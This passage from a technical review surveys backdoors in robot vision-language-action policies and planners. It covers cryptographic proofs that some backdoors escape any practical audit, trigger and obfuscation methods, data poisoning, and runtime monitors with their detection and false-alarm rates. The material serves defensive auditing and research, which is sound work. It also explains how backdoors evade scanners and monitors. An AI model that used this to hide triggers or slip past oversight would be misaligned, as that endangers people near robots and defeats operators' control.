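Ahmed and colleagues make the strongest case that these features can explain a decision. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, *MIND* reports an early closure. Such a mismatch between what a policy represents and what it does would give an auditor a useful lead.

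Ahmed and colleagues also dispute a discouraging earlier result. By their account, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA, with most of the rest tied to a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the method, which averaged all the activations for a camera frame before analysing them. They found many general features when they analysed each token separately and kept a feature's name only if it still fitted on episodes not used to choose it.

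The disagreement matters for audits because a backdoor feature, like a memorised one, would be active in only a few scenes. If most of a policy's features are memorised pieces of training data, a backdoor feature would not stand out. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets, as many robot customers do, increases memorisation. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, an auditor could set aside the general features and investigate a shorter list of unusual ones.

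### Why this cannot yet rule out a backdoor

Explaining one observed failure is much easier than showing that no hidden behaviour exists. An autoencoder trained on recorded rollouts that never contain the trigger may not learn a feature for it. Even if it does, the feature may look dead, meaning it is never active in the recordings. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which sorts the features of several robot models by how often and how long they are active, leaves dead features out. Jin and colleagues also consider only features that were active in at least one rollout. Excluding dead features is sensible for studying normal behaviour, but it could remove the feature an auditor needs to find.

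The auditor also cannot treat every dead feature as suspicious. Midway through OpenVLA's layers, Jin and colleagues found that only 3.1% of the autoencoder's 32,768 features were ever active, which leaves nearly 32,000 dead.

Features also miss part of the network's activity. At the same layer, the autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. They attribute such failures to the way OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so that a small error can make it pick the wrong one. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95% in the same test. At least in OpenVLA, the robot needs the missing 0.1% to succeed, and a backdoor could be in it.

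Removing features also gives confusing results. Switching off a single highly ranked feature in the part of π0.5 that generates movements usually reduced success from about 96% to almost nothing, whatever the feature was supposed to represent. Doing the same in the part that processes images and language made almost no difference. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because the network stores the same information in several places. An auditor who switches off a suspicious feature and sees no change has therefore learned little. Jin and colleagues themselves conclude that the meaning of individual features "remains unclear".

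Probes have a similar weakness, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Grant and colleagues could read the type of instruction from each VLA model's activations with over 99% accuracy, even though the policies often ignored the instruction when the scene made the task obvious. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. This weakness limits Casper and colleagues' argument about the flattering chatbot, which depended on the relevant information being absent. A kitchen policy has to represent mugs to handle them, so an auditor will always find information about a blue mug and has to show that it doesn't affect decisions it shouldn't.

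Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that a hijacked policy's internal activity could look fairly ordinary. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them over the activations in two late layers while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. A real UR10e arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never switched without the overwriting. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs.

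They conclude that these policies store movements tied to fixed positions, and that the scene determines which movement is used. If so, a backdoor that makes a robot carry off the wrong box might only need to trigger a movement the policy already has. Every feature active during the theft could then have an accurate, harmless-sounding label, because the tampering would be in how the movement is selected.

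TrojAI's one direct attempt to find a backdoor with sparse autoencoders also failed. Reese and colleagues describe a comparison between a clean language model and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 12 layers and checked whether the trigger changed the set of active features more in the tampered model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did "talkative", a harmless word included as a control. The researchers could not identify a feature for the trigger even though they knew what it was. They tested only one model of each kind, so the result does not show that the method can never work.

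The VLA studies examined ordinary policies, so they don't show how well these tools would work on a planted backdoor. One promising use would be trigger inversion, which needs a target that policies otherwise lack. A feature that reliably controls the gripper could be that target, and the auditor could search for the smallest image change that activates it at the wrong moment. Ordinary reasons to open or close a gripper would produce many false leads, and the auditor would have to test each one on the robot.

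## Backdoors that provably escape detection

Cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner could find certain backdoors. The proofs concern precisely defined models and auditors, and few of those models resemble a robot policy, so an operator has to check what each proof covers.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can train the model honestly, or it can use a tampered procedure that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any loan application to reverse the model's decision.

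An auditor receives one model and has to say which procedure produced it. Let d again be a test's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every practical test,

|d − f| ≈ 0

A test is practical if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is a security parameter (roughly, the length of the key). As n grows, the difference has to shrink faster than 1/n², 1/n³ and 1 over every other fixed power of n.

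When d and f are equal, they cancel out of the formula for the value of a passed audit, leaving the operator's initial probability. An operator who put the risk of a backdoor at 1% before the audit should still put it at 1% afterwards.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one, and white-box undetectable if this is true even of tests that can read all the weights. Both definitions compare the tampered model with models from one particular honest training procedure. It could be indistinguishable from those models and still look odd next to models trained another way.

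### Why queries cannot find a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. The writer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a practical amount of time.

In the construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the tampered model checks its input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives exactly the original model's output. An auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The result holds for any model and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but impractical to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes.

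In a simplified version of the construction, which uses a secret checksum instead of a signature, a random input passes an n-bit checksum with probability 1/2ⁿ. At 100 bits, an auditor would need to try about 10³⁰ random inputs to expect one to pass. By comparison, 300,000 clean rollouts would take one robot more than a year.

No efficient procedure can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with white-box access to the full model, so trigger inversion must fail. The auditor might still notice the signature check itself, since the proof does not guarantee that it stays hidden and a coffee-making policy has no need for one. But recognising it among billions of weights would be hard with today's tools.

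Catching an attacker using the backdoor doesn't solve the problem either. The backdoor is "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, and blocking the known triggers leaves all the others working. Further training usually doesn't remove the backdoor. Ordinary data never satisfies the check, so the gradients for that part of the network are zero.

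The theorem covers a model that gives one answer to one input, whereas a robot policy acts on a stream of images that its own movements change. This difference should not matter for tests in simulation. A simulator connected to a policy is a program that queries the policy and uses each answer to choose the next query, and the definition already allows such programs. Therefore, no simulated test campaign of practical length could find the backdoor, however cleverly the testers chose the scenes.

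Noise in physical sensors makes these backdoors harder to trigger. If a signature is 2,048 bits long and the camera misreads one bit in 100, all the bits will arrive intact about once in 870 million attempts. A typed request has no such noise, so a planner that takes text input is more exposed than a policy that takes camera images. But noise is not a reliable defence, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some disturbance. Their work is entirely mathematical, and how well a camera could pick up such a trigger is an open question.

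### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The white-box results in the same paper are stronger but much narrower, covering only two training methods, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of simple units called ReLUs. In both, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training changes only the last layer. The attacker uses the right data and follows the training method exactly, but tampers with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but contain a hidden pattern that the attacker can exploit.

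An auditor could find that regularity only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For random Fourier features, the problem is as hard as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, the kind of problem that encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on. For the ReLU network, the problem is sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern in a few of very many coordinates. An efficient algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

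Unlike the signature version, these backdoors reveal their key to anyone who compares one triggered input with its original, because the trigger is the same small change added to every input.

A more damaging objection to the lattice-based version, raised in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), is that someone without the key can efficiently find harmful input changes that work better than the backdoor's own. The backdoor is still undetectable, but having the key gives the attacker no advantage. Such a network is a concern for its operator whether or not anyone tampered with it.

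*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody tested it on a real architecture. The proof does not apply to VLA models, which have many trained layers and usually start from somebody else's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image classifiers, including transformers. These are much closer to a robot's perception module, but still not close to a policy that outputs movements.

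Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors in some deep networks can escape detection even by an auditor with unlimited computing power. The honest and tampered procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, so no test can reliably tell which procedure produced a given model. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random table that compresses the input, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Inputs must also be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

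In this case the gap between d and f is small but not negligible. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the gap is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a camera image from 150,000 numbers to 1,500 would give a gap of about 0.1. A test with a false-alarm rate of 10% could then detect at most 20% of the backdoored models, and passing it would lower the risk that a model is backdoored from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 112.

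Unlike a usual trigger, the key lets the attacker change an image a great deal while the network's output hardly changes. On a robot, this would probably be more useful for hiding a change from a perception module than for making a gripper open on command. The theorem also doesn't cover current VLA models, because they process images with trained layers rather than fixed random ones.

A buyer might respond by demanding proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that this isn't enough when the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The buyer would have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were truly random. Such proofs require considerably more work from the supplier than the training itself. They also suit a buyer who only rents computing power, whereas most robot companies want the supplier's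 expertise too.

### If honest suppliers scramble their models

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every honest supplier obfuscates its models, and shows that white-box undetectable backdoors are then possible for any training method. These backdoors are also non-replicable.

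The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. A clean model and a tampered one behave differently only on inputs that nobody can find without the key. Scrambling hides the check for those inputs from anyone who reads the code. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist.

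Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a robot's planner, the trigger could be a request that reads normally. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still considers this kind of obfuscation impractical.

If honest suppliers deliver ordinary, readable weights, the buyer can recognise a scrambled model and refuse it. Scrambling also adds computation, so a policy that has to run several times a second could hardly use it.

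### An attacker who only supplies data

All these attackers control more than the training data. They choose the random numbers, alter the finished model or write the program directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks what is left for an attacker whose secret enters the training only through the labels on examples. The central lemma takes four steps:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, labels some examples by that rule and trains on them. Nothing else in the training depends on the rule.
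2. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs.
3. Watching whether the model misbehaves therefore reveals, with few errors, whether a new input satisfies the rule. The training procedure has learned the rule from the labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well.

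An attacker who works through the labels cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. A secret key doesn't help, because a white-box defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by its own secret number, added up the results and divided by 1,024, and depended on whether the remainder was at least 512. Another experiment used three backdoors from earlier research. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs after training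 with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the labels without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment only shows that ordinary training, the method most attackers would use, fails on such a rule.

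In a further test, the trigger was a set of one to ten words that all had to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed either as many examples as the attacker or one step more, where each step roughly triples the number. When an existing trigger-inversion tool proposed the examples and the labels came from the tampered model's own behaviour, the defender did equally well for one or two words. At ten words, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

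This is of limited help to an auditor, because a buyer who inspects a policy before deployment normally has no trigger examples, and a handful would not be enough for many rules. With ten triggers from the easy rule, the defender's accuracy was between 48% and 54%, so an investigator with records of ten incidents would have learned nothing about what triggered them.

Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting that one exists, as Kaneko acknowledges. Someone who holds a set of labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. An audit has to tell a clean model from a tampered one, and the theorem does not cover that task.

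For a robot policy, the labels would be the recorded movements in its training data. The theorem fits fairly well when an attacker contributes demonstrations in which the gripper opens whenever a secret rule holds, although the proof assumes independent examples and each image in a demonstration depends on the movement before it. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who designs the images themselves around a secret key, or a company that delivers a finished policy. It may or may not cover someone who buys an expired web domain that hosts training images.

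### Deciding about one input at a time

An operator could tolerate a backdoor in the model if a detector reliably flagged the trigger when it arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, can read everything inside the function, and has to say which pair they received.

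With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is far below 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

The defence trains many replacements for the suspect function on that function's outputs, then takes a majority vote. If ε is one in a million, a training set of 200,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any on which the original and altered functions differ. Without such an input, the training data contains no evidence of the backdoor, so the replacement will tend to give the original output on the trigger and disagree with the suspect function. The defence works only if 200,000 examples are enough to learn the function, which requires V to be well below 200,000.

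The same defence is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow a faster defence. If all inputs are equally likely, as the proof assumes, a change to a decision tree that affects very few inputs must involve an unusually long branch, so the defender only needs to check the length of the branch that the current input follows. For general programs of practical size, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that obfuscation can stop any efficient defender from doing noticeably better than guessing at random, under the same two cryptographic assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues use.

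The positive result is of little use for a large robot policy. If V is roughly the number of weights, a policy with two billion weights would need ε to be far below one in two billion. At ten images a second, a robot takes more than six years to see two billion images. Real attackers also choose their triggers instead of leaving them to chance, which violates the assumption the defence depends on. The negative result still holds, since choosing the trigger only helps the attacker.

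Christiano and colleagues note that information about how the function was produced could help the defender. In their obfuscated example, anyone who had the original key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. A supplier who tampered with a policy would be unlikely to hand over such information, but its potential value is a reason to ask for training records even when the weights are available.

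### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) seek a way to remove backdoors without having to detect them, and without harming models that have none. They aim for an output that is essentially the same whether or not the supplier tampered with the model. Their methods only query the model and assume nothing about it except that it passes a basic accuracy check. They instead make assumptions about the true relationship that the model is meant to capture, which the attacker does not control.

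The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute (x + u) + (y − u). Even if an attacker chose x and y, u randomizes each sum the program is given, so the sums are rarely ones it gets wrong. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

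For a model whose correct output is close to linear, the method draws a line through the suspicious input and runs the model on two random points on that line. Suppose these points are 8 and 10 units from the input and the outputs are 26 and 32. The output rises by 3 per unit, so at the suspicious input it should be 26 − 24, or 2. The method never runs the model on the suspicious input itself, and it takes the median of many such estimates in case a few of the random points are bad.

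Small errors in the answers become larger errors in the estimate. If the two answers had been 25.9 and 32.1, the estimate would have been 1.1, so errors of 0.1 would have become an error of 0.9. The basic theorem requires the model to be about 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the result needs to be, where n is the number of input values. This factor is 120 for a component that reads six joint angles and three million for one that reads a camera image with 150,000 numbers. With the camera image, a result accurate to a centimetre would need a model accurate to about three nanometres.

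Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover relationships close to a polynomial, where the errors grow much faster, and Fourier-heavy functions, a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For Fourier-heavy functions, the method can produce a whole clean model. It uses the suspect model to find which terms matter, then estimates their sizes from trusted data.

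As far as anyone knows, the mapping from a kitchen scene to an arm movement belongs to none of these classes. A small learned controller that corrects joint positions might be close enough to linear, at least near one working position. Even then, the proof assumes inputs spread evenly over a known region, whereas a robot's next inputs depend on its own movements.

Small errors can also add up over repeated use. In the basic method for linear functions, the attacker can still choose the error in each answer, within the permitted limit. This is harmless for a single prediction, but a robot that is off by 0.1 mm in the same direction for 200 steps ends up 2 cm away unless feedback corrects it. An improved version removes this systematic bias if the noise in the true data is benign, but its guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time.

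A more familiar defence is to average the model's outputs over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this worsens the model's performance. Noise strong enough to hide a mug used as a trigger would probably also hide the objects the robot should handle.

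For policies that act in a loop, the available guarantee depends on where the trigger is. Bharti and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) recounts. The defender records clean runs, works out which directions the robot's observations normally vary in, and removes everything else from each new observation before the policy sees it. If s is a normal observation, t the trigger and P the operation that keeps only the normal directions, then

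P(s + t) = P(s) + P(t) = s + 0

provided that t lies entirely outside those directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies this to learned controllers for mobile-phone networks and states that condition as an assumption. Its experiments restored full performance with as few as eight clean observations.

The 2024 paper built a trigger inside the normal directions, and the backdoor survived. Many triggers that researchers have used on robots could also lie inside those directions and survive. A kitchen robot sees mugs every day, so a mug used as a trigger could be one of them. An arm that moves all six joints in its normal work already varies in all six dimensions, so the method would leave an altered starting pose unchanged.

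## Detecting a backdoor while the robot runs

An auditor working before deployment must guess which of countless words, objects and poses might trigger a backdoor. Once the robot is running, an attacker has to present the trigger to cause any harm, so a monitor running alongside the policy only has to detect that something is wrong with the current input.

An operator who relies on runtime detection accepts that a tampered robot may already be working near people. The monitor has to keep up with the robot, raise an alarm before the robot does harm, and avoid false alarms over thousands of ordinary tasks. The detectors in this section that monitor a policy also need access to its activations as it runs, so they don't work with a closed model on a vendor's server. They learn what is normal from rollouts of the suspect policy, so the operator has to be confident that those rollouts contain no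 trigger.

### An uncertainty score and a repaired image

TrustVLA, a detector from July 2026, is based on a pattern that its developers saw in policies with the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors. A VLA model cuts the camera image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called an image token. At every layer, TrustVLA passes each token's activations through the model's own output layer, which gives a score for each of the V entries in the model's vocabulary. It adds up the exponentials of these scores to get the token's "evidence" E, and computes an uncertainty

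u = V / (E + 2V)

Suppose V is 4 and three patches have evidence of 4, 12 and 32. Their uncertainties are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.10, which reflect real differences between parts of the scene. If a trigger adds 100 to each patch's evidence, the uncertainties become 0.036, 0.033 and 0.029, which are nearly equal. *TrustVLA* reports this flattening in the late layers for both attacks, along with unusually uneven uncertainty in the earliest layers.

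The detector scales each of five such measurements by its normal spread in clean runs, then combines them into one score. It flags an image if the score exceeds a threshold set slightly above nearly all the clean scores. Setting the threshold requires no triggered examples and fairly few clean ones. In a test on stored measurements, a threshold based on five clean samples wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean cases, and one based on 40 samples wrongly flagged 2.5%.

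After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the trigger in the image. It lists the patches that receive more attention in late layers than in the network as a whole, covers small groups of them (at most 16 of 256 patches) and recomputes the score each time. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills in that region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region does, it reports a fault so the robot can stop.

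On LIBERO, this reduced BadVLA's attack success from 100% to 7.0% on average and INFUSE's from 100% to 2.2%, with little effect on performance without the trigger. Attack success here is the relative drop in the robot's success rate when the trigger is present. For example, if a robot succeeds in 92.8% of ordinary runs and 84.0% of triggered ones, attack success is 9.5%.

Detection worked better than repair. The score flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA rollouts and none of 2,000 clean ones. On the LIBERO-10 tasks it flagged all 500 triggered rollouts, but the robot still failed in 80 of them, compared with 36 of 500 without the trigger. When the researchers gave the software the trigger's exact location, success rose from 84.0% to 91.6%, so most of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong region.

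The researchers also tried TrustVLA on a real six-jointed arm running π0.5, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. With the block in view, the undefended robot succeeded in 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24 successes, close to the 17 and 28 without the block.

Repairing the image is risky when the trigger is a physical object. The purple block is still on the table, but the repaired image no longer shows it, so the policy may steer the arm into it. Repair is also slower than monitoring. Monitoring added between 6 and 21 milliseconds to a policy that needed a little over 100 milliseconds, while the published averages suggest that each search and repair took about 0.4 seconds. When people are near the robot, an operator may do better to use only the alarm and stop the robot.

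Bera, a related defence from some of the same researchers, also repairs images. It masks image tokens that are both far from the normal range and unusually prominent in late layers, and a decoder network then redraws the image. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it with two VLA models on four real-robot tasks, running 30 trials of each combination. Attack success fell from at least 90% to at most 13.3%. The trigger in those trials was a checkerboard that filled a tenth of the view. A red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene, was harder to remove.

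### Learning what is normal inside the policy

TMT, a detector from October 2026, trains two small networks on clean rollouts. Each network gives a high score when the policy's internal activity differs from what that network learned, so TMT does not depend on one known pattern.

One network learns what the tokens entering the policy's main network normally look like. During training, it receives a mixture of normal tokens X and random noise ε,

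Z = (1 − t)X + tε

and learns to output ε − X. When t is 0, the mixture contains no noise. Since the noise averages zero and the network cannot predict it, the best output is −X. Adding the network's output to X should therefore leave almost nothing if the tokens are familiar, and the score is the average square of what is left. If one number in a token is 0.80 and the network returns −0.78, the remainder is 0.02. If the network returns −0.50 for a less familiar token, the remainder is 0.30 and its square is 225 times as large. The network also receives an average of the previous tokens, because what a robot sees depends on what it saw a moment earlier.

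The other network learns how the policy's layers normally change the tokens. If H is the set of tokens at one layer and H′ the set at the next, it predicts

Δ = (H′ − H) / σ

from H alone, where σ is the usual size of the change at that layer. A large error means that the layer is doing something it doesn't do in clean runs. This could expose an attack like GoBA, in which the arm competently carries off the wrong object, because the computation behind a movement may be abnormal even when the movement is not. TMT raises an alarm if either network's score exceeds its threshold.

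The second network monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, which TMT can choose only after the token network flags a rollout of a task that was in the clean training data. If the layer errors in that rollout are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair with the largest excess error and monitors it from then on. TMT does not require confirmation that the rollout was malicious, so a false alarm could point the monitor at the wrong layers. The detector is also incomplete until the trigger has appeared once during a familiar task.

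### Tasks the detector has not seen

Robots regularly get new tasks, which legitimately change the images, instructions and movements. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would be useless after each change. *TMT* tests for this problem by fitting detectors on clean rollouts of three LIBERO-10 tasks and evaluating them on other tasks in the set. The rates in the table are shares of rollouts, not of models. The delay is the average number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, where each query produces one chunk of movements.

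| Attack | TMT: detection | TMT: false alarms | TMT: delay | TrustVLA: detection | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA did worse than its detection rates suggest. On GoBA, it tended to score clean rollouts higher than triggered ones (AUC 0.268). On DropVLA, none of its alarms came after the trigger appeared, so the trigger did not cause any of the detections counted in its 0.4% detection rate.

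The most likely explanation is that TrustVLA looks for the kind of internal disturbance found in BadVLA and INFUSE, both of which make the robot fail outright. A policy under GoBA still manipulates objects competently, so its uncertainty may be similar to that in an ordinary task. Detectors designed to catch failing robots had the same difficulty. For example, ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA rollout but only 15.14% of the GoBA ones.

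This test also went beyond TrustVLA's stated scope, which covers triggers that occupy a small region of the image. *TrustVLA* does not claim robustness to triggers outside the image or to severe changes in the robot's surroundings. DropVLA's trigger in this test included a word as well as the red dot. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which TrustVLA is meant to handle, but the robot also picks that object up. Unfamiliar tasks account for only part of the failure. When the detectors were fitted on clean rollouts from every task, TrustVLA still caught only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts and 10% of DropVLA rollouts, with false-alarm rates of about 22%.

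However, the comparison may favour TMT. *TMT* describes the comparison as post hoc, and the researchers who ran it had built TMT and adapted the competing methods themselves. When TrustVLA's developers tested it on the suites they had calibrated it for, they saw no false alarms. The gap between zero and 50.86% is wide enough that some of it could come from the adaptation.

TMT's results on new tasks depend almost entirely on the network that monitors layer changes. That network alone caught 83.43% of GoBA rollouts and 73.6% of DropVLA rollouts. The token network caught 0.57% and 15.2%, down from 95.4% and 100% on familiar tasks. However, the layer network monitored layers chosen after an earlier incident. An operator whose robot has never encountered its trigger has no such incident to guide the choice, and will probably get results on new tasks closer to the token network's.

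The detection delay also matters. An alarm 0.28 queries after GoBA's trigger appears would usually stop the arm before it had done much with the box. A successful DropVLA attack opens the gripper within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing, so an alarm 5.68 queries after the trigger is too late to prevent the first drop, though it can still prevent the next one.

In a small test on a real WidowX arm, TMT caught every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms. The arm ran the π0.5 policy with the GoBA backdoor. When the trigger, an aubergine, was in view, the robot picked up a knife instead of putting a carrot in a pot as instructed. The researchers fitted TMT on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. If there were 60 clean rollouts, as the published percentages imply, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

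RND, a much simpler anomaly detector, also got a perfect score on the real arm, but it caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts in simulation. The backdoor was probably easy to detect in the physical tasks. There are no published results for TMT or TrustVLA on triggers such as a starting pose or a pattern in the robot's past actions.

### How many alarms are real

Laboratory tests use similar numbers of triggered and clean rollouts, but in daily use a trigger would be rare. Suppose that it appears in one rollout in 10,000, and that TMT performs as it did on GoBA. In 10,000 rollouts, the expected numbers are

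real alarms: 1 × 0.8343 ≈ 0.83

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.0857 ≈ 857

so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A robot that does 200 tasks a day would produce about 17 false alarms a day and a real one every two months. Staff who had cleared several hundred false alarms would be likely to clear the real one as well.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 12,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 36,000 clean rollouts without an alarm. The DropVLA test had a 0% false-alarm rate, but its percentages are consistent with only 250 clean rollouts. If that was the number, the true rate could still be 1.2%, and at that rate only about one alarm in 160 would be real.

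Refitting the detector for each new task would help a great deal. When fitted on clean rollouts of all the tasks, TMT caught 95.4% of GoBA rollouts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of clean ones, so about one alarm in 64 would be real. An operator could collect the clean rollouts while the robot practises the new task away from people.

The number of alarms can also reveal an attack. If an attacker left the trigger in place all day, the detector would flag about 167 of 200 rollouts instead of 17, an obvious increase. An attacker who needs only one triggered rollout could still hide it among the false alarms.

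### Screening the plan

Other checks evaluate what the robot is about to do, without inspecting the network. They therefore also work with closed models, and their results don't depend on how well an attacker has hidden a backdoor in the weights.

For planners, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a separate language model as a judge. The paper comes from a Binghamton University group that includes several of the people who developed the MuTRAP attack. It gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Each of these steps may look acceptable, and a dozen harmless steps may separate them.

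PROTEA first reduces the description of the room to the objects that the plan involves. It then checks the plan one step at a time. The judge receives the next step, the current state of those objects and the steps so far, and decides whether the step is malicious. If it is, the robot halts. Otherwise, another call to a language model updates the state, recording for instance that the cup now contains bleach.

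To test this, the researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans from VirtualHome. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. No tampered planner produced these plans, so the results measure how well a judge recognises harm. A real attacker might choose harms that are harder to recognise.

When the judge was given the whole plan and the full room description at once, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and Phi-4 only 50.7%. Checking the plan step by step helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones flag too many harmless plans. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, and the share of harmful plans caught did not improve. These stronger judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin, switching a light back on or throwing away clean towels. All six judges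 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

The 92.9% also depends on how common harmful plans were in the test. If half the plans were harmful, that figure means about 7% of harmless plans set off false alarms. At that rate, in a home where one plan in 10,000 is harmful, about one alarm in 770 would be real.

The judges were worst at noticing the loss of important items, such as keys, a wallet or a phone thrown in the bin. Throwing things away is a normal chore, and the harm depends on what the item is worth to its owner. In Altaweel and colleagues' demonstration on a real robot, a plan for serving coffee also throws away a box with someone's medicine inside.

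In PROTEA's published procedure, the judge does not receive the user's request, so a trigger word in the request can't affect it. However, the judge also can't detect when a harmless plan differs from what the user asked for. The method assumes that the operator can trust the judge, which would be doubtful if the judge and the planner came from the same downloaded model. The judge also checks only the plan, so a tampered policy could receive safe instructions and do something else.

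### Limits that the policy cannot change

A backdoor in a robot's planner or policy cannot turn off the robot's physical limits if those limits run separately and the planner or policy has no access to their settings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, has clauses on monitoring speed, restricting where a robot can move, keeping a distance from people, and limiting power and force. Some movement restrictions are mechanical stops, and others are in software.

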